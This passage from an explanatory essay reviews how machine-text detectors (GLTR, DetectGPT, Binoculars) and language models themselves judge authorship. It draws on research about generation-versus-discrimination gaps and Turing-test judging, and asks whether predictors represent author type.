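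The experiment used only three wordings and no worked examples in the prompt. It also left out chat models, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them. Assistants have since become much better at answering questions, including who wrote a text, as Yuan and colleagues' results for 2026 models show. Grammar also suits direct measurement, because the better sentence is usually the more probable one, and nothing similar holds for authorship. So the result is a reason to doubt that a wrong answer means the model lacks the information, but it doesn't show that likelihood is the true measure of what a model represents about an author.

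Direct measurement has also become harder. Two days before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users get the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. For many commercial models, outsiders can now get a verdict only by asking the model for one.

### From GLTR to Binoculars

Most detectors that use a language model's probabilities build on the likelihood score. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool that helps people see the difference between human and machine text. For each word, a detection model such as a small GPT-2 computes the word's probability, its rank among the model's predictions, and the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many words. The tool colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Machine text is mostly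 green and yellow, while human text has more red and purple, even where the model gave a different word high probability.

Gehrmann and colleagues tried this on 50 articles from each of six sources, three human and three machine. The average probability separated human from machine text with an AUC of 0.71, and the share of words in each colour did so with an AUC of 0.87. They also tested 35 students, whose accuracy rose from 54% without the colours to 72% with them after a brief tutorial.

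Likelihood alone ignores what the alternatives would have scored. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, added that comparison. The method works in four steps:

1. Hide two-word stretches of the passage until 15% of its words are gone, and let a second model, T5, fill the gaps. Repeat this to get about 100 slightly different versions.
2. Compute the log probability of the original and of every version under the scoring model.
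3. Subtract the average for the versions from the figure for the original, and divide by the standard deviation of the versions.
4. Call the passage machine-written if the result exceeds a threshold.

If the original has a log probability of −210 and its altered versions average −225 with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 3. Almost any change to a machine's own wording tends to make the text less probable, whereas changes to a person's wording may move the probability up or down. Mitchell and colleagues remark that a model that imitates people imperfectly in effect puts a watermark on its own text, without anyone intending it.

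On news articles, with each of five models scoring its own samples, DetectGPT reached an average AUC of 0.97, against 0.83 for likelihood. DetectGPT's score is consistent with the argument that training removes whatever a model could use to recognise its own text, even though the samples came from the models' unaltered probabilities. DetectGPT needs a second network and some 100 extra runs of the first one, far more computation than a model has available when it predicts a token. That doesn't explain the 0.83 for likelihood, which needs no extra computation. The models, the largest of which had 20 billion parameters, probably just imitated news writing imperfectly.

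DetectGPT worked best when the scoring model had also generated the text, which is rarely possible in practice. It was also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) compares each token with the alternatives at the same position instead of using rewritten passages.

Prompts cause a further difficulty, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the capybara problem. Ask GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the reply will contain very improbable combinations of words. Someone who scores the reply without knowing the prompt will take it for human. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the surprise that a text causes by the surprise one should expect at that point in the text. Its numerator is the log-perplexity, which is the likelihood score with the sign reversed. The denominator is the cross-perplexity,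 which uses two models. At every position i it takes all possible next tokens v, and averages how surprising each would be to model 2, weighted by how probable model 1 considers it:

B(x) = −ℓ₁(x) / [−(1/n) × Σᵢ Σᵥ P₁(v | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) log P₂(v | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

A low B means that the text is hardly more surprising than a machine's own choices would have been. With two versions of Falcon-7B, Binoculars labelled a text as machine-written if its B was below 0.901. The capybara text had a higher perplexity than the average human text, but its B was 0.73, so Binoculars correctly labelled it as machine text. The correction can also change a verdict from "machine" to "human". The birthday message has a log-perplexity of 1.54, which looks machine-like. But if the expected surprise at those words is 1.6, because birthday messages are predictable whoever sends them, B is 0.96, which is above the threshold.

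Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging one human text in 10,000.

### How these detectors do on newer benchmarks

Later tests have been less kind. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* gives AUCs for three of the methods on several collections, of which four show the spread:

| Texts | Likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
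|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 texts from the RAID benchmark | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Chinese social media posts | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Summaries | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Other comparisons from 2026 also found that Binoculars is the best of the family and that results vary greatly. In *WaveDetect* (2026), Binoculars averaged 0.84 on texts from 11 models, and Fast-DetectGPT scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on successive versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an average of 0.67 for Fast-DetectGPT on one collection of news articles, but 0.81 and 0.93 on two others.

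*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors in eight languages on texts from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. Binoculars had an average F1-score of 68%, likelihood 55% and Fast-DetectGPT 48%. A classifier trained on the benchmark's own training texts scored 96%, so the likelihood methods missed plenty of evidence. Small changes to the text were especially damaging. Inserting, deleting or swapping characters lowered Binoculars' score from 76% to 46%.

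Detectors sometimes rank human and machine text backwards. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), DetectGPT had an average AUC of only 0.16 on texts translated into another language and back. In *DetectZoo*, plain likelihood scored 0.30 on news articles by Qwen2-7B, which means it usually rated them as more human than the human-written ones. Reversing its verdicts would help with those articles but hurt with articles by a DeepSeek model of the same size, where it scored 0.58.

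### Small models as detectors

One might expect a larger model, which predicts text better, to be the better detector too. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found the opposite. They took models with between 70 million and 6.7 billion parameters and had each score human texts and the output of many other models, using DetectGPT's comparison with rewritten versions. These are the AUCs for two detectors from the same family, OPT:

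| Source of the machine texts | OPT-125M as detector | OPT-6.7B as detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DistilGPT2, a very small model | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Average over all sources | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The larger model is the better detector only on text it generated itself. Stopping training early had a similar effect to using a smaller model. In the Pythia family, the final version of each model was a worse detector than versions from the middle of its training.

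The size effect is not universal. With plain likelihood, both OPT models reached an AUC of 0.94 on GPT-4's texts, but the larger one still failed on the output of small models, scoring 0.40 on texts by OPT-125M.

Mireshghallah and colleagues explain this by how tightly a model fits its training data. A small or half-trained model has learned the broad regularities of text, which the output of nearly every model shares, and it predicts all of that output better than human text. A large model predicts human text so well that a small model's clumsy text is harder for it to predict, so it gives the clumsy text the more "human" score.

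This is hard to reconcile with reading the score as a model's belief about the author. A better predictor should have better-founded beliefs, and further training should not make them worse. The change of sign is even harder to explain. If OPT-6.7B's score reflected an internal estimate of author type, a high score would have to mean "machine" for GPT-4's texts and a low score would have to mean "machine" for DistilGPT2's. The score more plausibly measures how closely a text fits the detector's own predictions, and that fit correlates positively with machine authorship for some generators and negatively for others.

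Small models' texts are comparatively easy to detect for a classifier trained on labelled examples. In *From Text to Source*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on the texts of one language model at a time and tested them on the texts of others, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The classifiers generally did worse on texts from larger models. So although OPT-6.7B's likelihoods put small models' texts in the wrong order, those texts are not inherently hard to detect.

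Binoculars shows the same gap between fit and authorship in extreme cases. Hans and colleagues generated random sequences of tokens, which no person would write, and Binoculars scored them as human with high confidence. The US Constitution, which language models have largely memorised, scored 0.76, well inside the machine range. Hans and colleagues don't consider the Constitution's score a malfunction, because they say the score predicts whether a similar language model could have generated the text, and such a model could easily reproduce the Constitution. An assistant that gives the text a machine-like score would still name the convention of 1787 if asked who wrote it.

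## Models that generate well and judge badly

At least in 2023 and 2024, language models often wrote good answers but judged answers badly on tasks that have nothing to do with authorship. People usually find it easier to judge an answer than to produce one. Many who could not write a good summary of a news article can recognise one. If language models were like people in this way, a model that writes convincing human text should have little trouble recognising it, and a failure would suggest that something is missing inside the model.

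### Writing an answer and picking one

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, which covered dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension, common sense and logical inference. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and human raters judged whether it was correct. In the other, it picked the correct answer from a list. The hypothesis is that if a person and a model write equally well, the person understands better:

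g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

Here g is performance at generating, u is performance at understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin.

On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models wrote better responses than people did but was worse than people at picking the right response from a set of options. Both models showed this pattern on 7 datasets. The gap grew when the wrong options were harder to spot. GPT-4 always found the right summary of a news article when the other summaries described unrelated content, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate. If the list had five or fewer summaries, 19% is worse than guessing, which would mean GPT-4 tended to prefer the subtly wrong summaries.

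In a second experiment, a model wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story in which three friends spend years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design. West and colleagues also tested people on the models' passages, but they assumed, without testing it, that people can answer such questions about their own writing.

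The human side of the comparison combines different people. The datasets' human-written reference answers represented human writing, and crowdworkers did the picking. Nobody checked whether the individuals who write as well as GPT-4 also pick better. The image experiments also combined different networks on the machine side, with Midjourney drawing the pictures and CLIP choosing among them. Those results can't show whether a network can judge what it makes.

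The two scores also have different scales. Guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time, whereas writing random words almost never does. Many wordings of a written answer could count as correct, but a pick had to match the reference answer. West and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing models with people on each task instead of comparing the two scores directly.

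### Picking from a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, removed the difference in chance levels. A model first answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling. The score of one of these answers, drawn at random, measures generation. The model then reads all its answers and picks the best one, and the score of that answer measures discrimination. The result is the difference between the two averages:

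DG-DIFF = S_disc − S_gen

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4-turbo, on school mathematics (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and open-ended instructions. They also tested two models with a different kind of training, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | Random answer | Picked answer | DG-DIFF |
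|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 37.1 | 20.2 | −16.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, GSM8K | 42.5 | 36.6 | −5.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, TriviaQA | 67.1 | 69.2 | +2.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.3 | +0.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, TriviaQA | 28.7 | 34.5 | +5.8 |
| Flan-UL2, TruthfulQA | 31.3 | 36.1 | +4.8 |

Among the 14 models, DG-DIFF was significantly positive in only two cases, both on TriviaQA. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at discriminating than at generating. A model that picked answers at random would have a DG-DIFF of zero, so most models did no better than random when choosing among the answers.

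But a model can be a fairly good judge and still have a small DG-DIFF, because its answers to the same question tend to be alike. Suppose a model answers 100 questions four times each. On 70 questions all four answers are right, on 20 all four are wrong, and on 10 two are right and two are wrong. An answer picked at random is right 75% of the time. Judging matters only on the 10 mixed questions, so a perfect judge reaches 80%. A judge that picks a right answer on 7 of those 10 reaches 77%, a DG-DIFF of just 2 points. On GSM8K, GPT-4-turbo could have gained at most 6.4 points, even with a perfect judge.

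Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of similarity by replacing the wrong answers with ones that were easier to rule out. On TriviaQA they used correct answers to other questions, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong numbers by 100. DG-DIFF rose on both, and on TriviaQA discrimination beat generation by a large margin.

Similar answers don't explain the clearly negative results, because they push DG-DIFF towards zero, not below it. Jiang and colleagues gave an unreadable pick the score of the worst available answer. Such picks were often under 5% of the total, too few to account for 17 points unless Llama 2 7B produced far more of them than usual. The model may have preferred wrong answers, much as some judges of authorship rank texts backwards.

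Changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Tripling the number of worked examples moved Llama 2 7B Chat from −2.8 to 0.1 on GSM8K, but moved the 13B version from −5.5 to −6.8. Adding written reasoning to the examples made little difference on the two tasks where Jiang and colleagues tried it.

The Flan models are the exception. Flan-T5 learned to fill gaps in a text from the words on both sides, whereas the other models learned to predict each token from the tokens before it. Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-token training favours generation over discrimination, though they caution that the models also differ in data and other ways. Flan-T5 can also process the whole prompt in both directions, so its internal state at the first candidate answer can depend on the last. This may help it compare answers, whatever the training objective.

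### Scoring every candidate

A model can also agree with itself about its favourite answer and disagree about all the others. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compare two scores over a whole set of candidate answers. For the candidate "mammal", the generator prompt is "A poodle is a kind of", and the validator prompt asks whether it is true that a poodle is a mammal. The scores are

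generator score = log [P(mammal) / (1 − P(mammal))]

validator score = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

When an answer has several tokens, the generator score uses only the first. If the model is consistent, the two scores should rise and fall together. For Gemma-2-2B, a small base model, their correlation over all pairs of words and categories was 0.76. It was lower among the true pairs alone (0.55) and the false pairs alone (0.45), because part of the overall correlation comes from both scores being higher for true pairs. The correlation was only 0.06 for the last word of a passage and 0.19 for trivia, but all the candidates in these two datasets were correct answers, which narrowed the range of scores. The correlation for the category task varied from 0.54 to 0.78 depending on how the prompts were worded.

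Yet Gemma-2-2B's validator score separated true category pairs from false ones very well, with an AUC of 0.97, so low agreement between the two scores doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement. "Mammal" is an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" mainly because people would say "dog", so a model can correctly give it a low probability there and still correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. The opposite case looks more like a real conflict. Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

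Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the model so that its validator scores ranked candidates in the same order as its generator scores. On the category task, the correlation rose to 0.94 and the AUC fell slightly, to 0.94. On trivia, the training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.57 but made the model much worse at generating answers. The average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's place among the model's predictions, fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

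The models in these three experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and those in *RankAlign* have only two or three billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a replication with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The gap has probably narrowed, since the strongest models Jiang and colleagues tested had a positive, if small, DG-DIFF on nearly every task.

### How a good generator yields a good classifier

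A theorem by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) seems to contradict these experiments. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that any base model that rarely generates errors can serve as a good classifier of errors.

Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The training data contain only valid texts. The classifier faces a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random from E, each equally likely. It calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

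err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of errors in what the model generates, and err_iiv is the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does.

The proof is short. The classifier makes two kinds of mistake:

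- It accepts an error whose probability exceeds 1/|E|. The model generates each such error more often than a random draw from E would, so their share among the random errors is at most their share in the model's output.
- It rejects a valid text whose probability is at most 1/|E|. Up to δ, training text falls below the threshold as often as the model's output does. The output below the threshold consists of errors and of at most |V| valid texts with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, which adds up to no more than |V|/|E|.

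No error appears in both items, so the errors in the two items total at most err. Adding the two items gives the inequality.

Rearranging the inequality gives an upper bound on the classifier's error rate. A version with prompts covers questions such as "When is this person's birthday?", which has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model gives a wrong date 2% of the time and δ is 1%, the classifier's error rate is at most (0.02 + 2/364 + 0.01)/2, or about 1.8%. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the inequality in the other direction. When a fact is impossible to learn, such as the birthday of someone the training data never mention, no classifier can do well, so a calibrated model has to generate errors.

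A network that writes mostly valid answers must have probabilities that contain the information needed to recognise valid answers. It can still fail, for several reasons, when asked to judge whether an answer is valid.

In the theorem, someone outside the model applies the threshold. The theorem guarantees nothing about the model's answer when it is asked a yes-or-no question. That answer is a different readout, and training does little to make the two agree. The person applying the threshold also needs to know |E|, which is easy to work out for birthdays but infeasible for essays.

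The random errors in the test are also much easier to detect than the errors a model makes itself. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong date with probability 0.3. That is about 109 times the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts the date. This barely hurts the classifier's score, because the test rarely includes that date. But *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* takes its candidates from the model's own output, where that date would come up often, so a classifier can satisfy the theorem and still be useless at choosing among them.

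Finally, the guarantee is weaker when the model is poorly calibrated. Next-token training keeps δ small, because if too much or too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. Post-training has other objectives, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

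Recent models also mix generating with checking. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. A model like this can judge its answer while still composing it, which should shrink the gap for mistakes it can detect.

### Passing as human and judging who is human

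A machine's success in a Turing test depends heavily on its instructions. Jones and Bergen's participants mostly took GPT-4.5 for the human when it was told to play an introverted student who knows internet culture. Jones remarks in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that prompting models to be indistinguishable from people is "relatively easy". In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model also passed in Finnish, although the researchers had expected it to struggle. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, their true accuracy could still plausibly be 65%.

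GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were bad at telling humans from machines in conversation transcripts. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, each model judged 500 transcripts, half of them with a human witness and half with a machine. GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time and GPT-4 36.4%, while the people who had held the conversations had been right 64.8% of the time. GPT-4 judged the most convincing witness, a prompted version of GPT-4, to be human in 70.9% of cases, but real people in only 34.8%. Both models identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine every time.

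The models' scores count against the paper's suggestion that they may lack representations fine enough to separate their own output from the human text they imitate. The paper infers this from their failure to tell the two apart, but reversing every verdict would have made GPT-4 right 64% of the time and GPT-3.5 69%, well above chance. Two likelihood-based detectors scored 62% and 69% on the same transcripts, with thresholds chosen to suit them. GPT-4 must have responded to some difference between the witnesses and mislabelled it. Both models mostly justified "human" verdicts by citing plausible replies and an informal tone, which a well-prompted machine can probably supply more reliably than a bored participant.

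GPT-4's accuracy rose from 36% to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could see its earlier verdicts, but not the correct answers. With so few transcripts, 58% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Newer models do much better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. Each pair has one human witness and one machine witness, and the judge has to say which is the human.

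| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| The original participants | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-4 scored 48.3% and GPT-3.5 39.9%. GPTZero, the commercial detector, did best with 89.4%, and the persona made little difference to it.

A judge who sees pairs cannot call everyone human, so the judge's criterion matters much less and accuracy is roughly an AUC. For Claude Opus 4.6, the percentages correspond to a d′ of about 2.4 without the persona and 0.3 with it. Accuracy is harder to interpret when judges see one conversation at a time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judging spoken dialogues averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several of the models called most dialogues human and one called most of them machine, so their low accuracy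 is weak evidence of how they would have ranked the dialogues.

The good scores in *Inverse Turing Bench* have several possible explanations. The best judges are newer than the witnesses, and Hager and colleagues note that the judges' training data may have included text by those witnesses. It may also have included some of the conversations themselves, since the transcripts were public. DistilBERT, a small network that Hager and colleagues trained on labelled pairs, reached 78.5%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, so the conversations contain patterns that a fairly simple system can learn. However, a classifier based on word frequencies alone scored 47.0%. GPTZero appears to rely on the style of recent language models, since it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which both leading language models always recognised.

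Stuart Watt proposed the inverted Turing test in 1996 to find out whether a machine recognises minds the way people do. By his standard, a judge passes if it is fooled by the same witnesses that fool people, so a perfect detector would fail. Hager and colleagues question whether the test measures this, given that a statistical detector does so well on it.

*Inverse Turing Bench* also does not measure a gap between generating and judging within one model, because none of its leading judges played a witness. The 2024 experiment comes closer, because GPT-4 judged witnesses built on GPT-4.

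### From correctness to authorship

The experiments on correctness give good reasons for caution about judgments of authorship. In both tasks, the verdict depends on how the question is worded, how similar the candidates are and where they come from. But unlike a wrong answer, machine authorship is not necessarily a defect in the output.

If a model writes that 17 × 24 = 418, anyone can find the mistake by multiplying, whoever wrote it. A message such as "Happy birthday, hope you have a great day" contains no mistake to find, and a person might have written the same words. Learning to give only correct answers doesn't make wrong answers any harder to identify, but a model that learns to write exactly as people do removes the difference that a judge of authorship needs. Judges can speed this up by explaining their verdicts. *HAL* (2026) collects 2,735 reasons that a language model gave for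 its verdicts on the same 557 games, to find out what would make a model's conversation more human-like.

The theorem about errors doesn't apply here either. If V is the set of texts that people write and E the set that machines write, many short texts belong to both, but V and E must be disjoint by definition. Even if we ignore this overlap, everything the model generates counts as an error, so err is 1, and the inequality guarantees only that the classifier is wrong no more than about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

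We could instead let E contain only texts that no person would write. The theorem would then guarantee a classifier that rejects such texts, but that classifier would accept a good imitation by a machine. Kalai and colleagues' classifier accepts a text when the model assigns it a probability above a threshold, whereas GLTR and its successors apply the same kind of threshold to the same number and treat a high value as a sign of machine authorship.

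A model that writes like a person but fails to recognise machine text is less puzzling than one that multiplies reliably but accepts wrong products. To multiply reliably, a model must compute something that bears on whether a product is right. But it can learn to write like a person from human text alone, without seeing any machine text to compare it with.

Post-training probably widens this difference. Developers reward correct answers, which can train a model to detect its mistakes before it finishes answering. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it sounds machine-written, unless the raters dislike the style.

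## What it means for a predictor to represent author type

A model that learned to write from human text might still keep track of who wrote the text it is reading. Whether it does depends partly on what "keeping track" means. The statement that a model represents author type can make at least five claims:

- The text carries the information, so that someone who knew how people and machines write could do better than chance.
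- An outsider can decode the information from the model's activations.
- The model uses the information when it predicts the next token.
- What the model uses concerns authorship, and not merely a style that usually goes with it.
- The model can report the author type when asked.

A model represents author type only if it has a latent variable that can be decoded in some way, is used in prediction, and is about authorship itself. The model need not be able to report this variable.

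Fields differ in what they count as a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that a system uses. On the loosest view, which is common in machine learning, any hidden layer represents the network's input, much as a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Baker and colleagues don't consider the stricter views more correct, because each view suits different research. But a question about a predictor calls for a strict view, because a quantity the predictor doesn't use can't explain its predictions.

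### Hard cases

The weakest claim, that a text contains evidence of its author's type, is false for some texts. A reply such as "Fine, thanks." may contain no such evidence. Other texts, such as watermarked prose, contain strong evidence, but a network without the watermark's word list will probably miss it.

Whether information is decodable also depends on how much processing the decoder may do. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before a simple linear decoder could identify it.

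A probe can decode a quantity that the network doesn't use for its predictions. For example, a network might compute the average sentence length of a passage in an early layer and never use it again. A probe could use this quantity to tell human from machine text, but deleting it would not change any of the network's predictions.

Authorship is hard to separate from style. Suppose a network has an internal quantity that is high for machine text and affects its predictions. A solicitor's letter with long, even sentences and no spelling mistakes may also raise this quantity, and the network will correctly predict more polished prose. When the network then reads that the letter dates from 1897, before language models existed, the quantity should fall if it tracks author type and stay the same if it tracks polish.

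A chatbot that imitates a named person is the opposite case. If it imitates Hemingway well, the best guess for its next word is roughly the word Hemingway would have used. Knowing that a machine wrote the text improves the guess only where the imitation differs from Hemingway's own writing. Training therefore rewards a network much more for recognising Hemingway's style than for representing that he is not the author.

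Correlation cannot settle whether a quantity represents author type or polish. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and Baker and colleagues point out that we could equally say such a neuron represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects or a bit of texture. One proposed way to decide is to ask what would count as an error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies three criteria to neural networks: a state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A high value for the solicitor's letter is a mistake if the network's quantity represents author type, but correct if it represents polish.

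Philosophers disagree about the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. But the two readings predict different behaviour whatever we call the quantity, as the letter from 1897 shows.

Finally, a model that writes out its reasoning can report author type without having used it to predict the text. When asked who wrote a passage, it can reread the passage, pick out the words "vibrant" and "crucial", and only then infer that an AI wrote it.

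### The mixture model

To see when a predictor would benefit from tracking author type, suppose that every training text has one author of type a, human or machine. The probability of a text is then

p(x) = Σ p(a) × p(x | a)

where the sum runs over the two types. This is a mixture model. Its prediction for the next word is also a weighted average, in which the weights are the probabilities of the two author types given the text so far.

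Suppose a certain word has a probability of 0.20 of coming next if the author is a machine and 0.10 if the author is human. At even odds, the prediction is

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15

If the text so far makes a machine author 90% likely, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.19.

Each new word then changes the weights through its likelihood ratio. If the word appears, the odds of a machine author double. Even odds become 2 to 1, or 67%, and if the same choice came up again, the predicted probability of the word would be about 0.167. If a different word appears instead, the even odds are multiplied by 0.80/0.90, the probability of a machine author drops to 47%, and the prediction would be about 0.147.

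### When training rewards the inference

Suppose the same choice comes up at every position, the choices are independent once the author is known, and machines write half of all texts. We can compare predictors by their extra log loss, in bits, relative to a predictor that is given the author type.

A predictor that never updates on the author predicts 0.15 every time. On a machine's text, this costs on average

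0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.15) + 0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.85) ≈ 0.013 bits per word

and on a person's text about 0.016 bits. The average of the two is 0.0144, which adds up to 1.4 bits over 100 words and 14.4 bits over 1,000. In real text, the loss grows only at positions where the two authors' next words differ.

A predictor that updates has a bounded loss. Multiplying its predictions together gives the mixture probability of the whole text, which cannot be less than half the probability under the true author:

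p(x) = ½ p(x | machine) + ½ p(x | human) ≥ ½ p(x | true author)

Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ p(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x | true author) + 1

The extra loss is therefore at most one bit, however long the text is. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this proof for any number of sources. If the true source has the prior probability p(a), the extra loss is at most log₂(1/p(a)). Averaged over sources, this is the entropy

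H(A) = Σ p(a) × log₂(1/p(a))

which is one bit for two equally likely types. The actual average is the mutual information between author and text, which is how much the text reveals about its author. A predictor pays once for finding out who is writing, and a text that reveals nothing costs nothing. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) has the same quantity in its bound on a predictor's error, divided by the length of the document, so the cost per word shrinks towards zero.

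In the example, the predictor that never updates has lost more than one bit after about 70 words. From then on, updating on the author is certain to be better on average.

### Rare and common machine text

This reward depends on how much machine text the training data contain. If they contain none, H(A) is 0 and there is no reward for tracking author type. A network trained on such data can still learn to tell polished writers from careless ones, and it would presumably treat a chatbot's prose as that of a very polished human writer.

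Now suppose that machines write one text in 1,000. The predictor that never updates predicts 0.1001, which is almost perfect for human text but loses about 64 bits on a 1,000-word machine text. Because machine texts are rare, the average loss over all texts is only 0.064 bits. Updating would save about 0.05 bits per text, compared with 13.4 bits when machines write half the texts, so training rewards updating about 250 times less. A network of limited size may do better to use its capacity for something else.

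Even a perfect predictor, starting at odds of 999 to 1 against a machine author, needs about 155 words of machine text on average to reach even odds. Until then, its predictions are close to those it would make for a human author.

The share of machine text can differ greatly between kinds of text. Machine text may be rare overall but common in product descriptions or after the phrase "As an AI language model", and the reward is larger in those cases.

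When machine text is common, tracking the author helps a predictor a lot, but dividing authors into human and machine may not be the most useful way to do it, because writing also varies among models and among people. With four kinds of human writer and four kinds of machine, all equally likely, there are three bits to learn about the author, and author type (human or machine) is only one of them. A network might keep eight probabilities, one for each kind of author, without separately representing the probability that the author is a machine. Someone examining the network could calculate that probability by adding four of the eight, even if the network never does.

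All this describes the best possible predictor of the training data, so it applies more directly to base models than to assistants. It shows what training pushes a network towards, but not how close a real network comes to it.

### The case that predictors infer their sources

Several studies suggest that networks learn to infer what kind of source they are reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a mixture model to explain why language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, and predicting the document well requires inferring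 that concept. The prediction for a prompt is then an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt.

With n examples in the prompt, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one is multiplied by

exp(n × r(θ))

where r(θ) is the average log likelihood ratio per example between the wrong concept and the right one. If r(θ) settles below zero for every wrong concept, their weights shrink exponentially as the examples add up. Prompts complicate the proof because they don't look like ordinary documents. A biography would normally go on to Einstein's occupation, not to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues show that the right concept still wins if each example says more about the concept than this mismatch obscures.

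They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. But the theorem assumes the model fits the training distribution exactly, so it concerns the model's predictions, not how the network computes them.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer partial internal representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the models' predictions. His simplest example is a toy encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes the propositions in a set A, another believes those in a different set B, and the third believes everything in both. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes, without naming the author's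 type.

Andreas trained a recurrent network on 10,000 such articles. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy, which is about as good as possible. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, an author who believes everything will by chance draw all five from one set in one case out of 16, which limits accuracy to 97.9%. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average state for articles by A-believers, 89% of what it generated fitted an A-believer.

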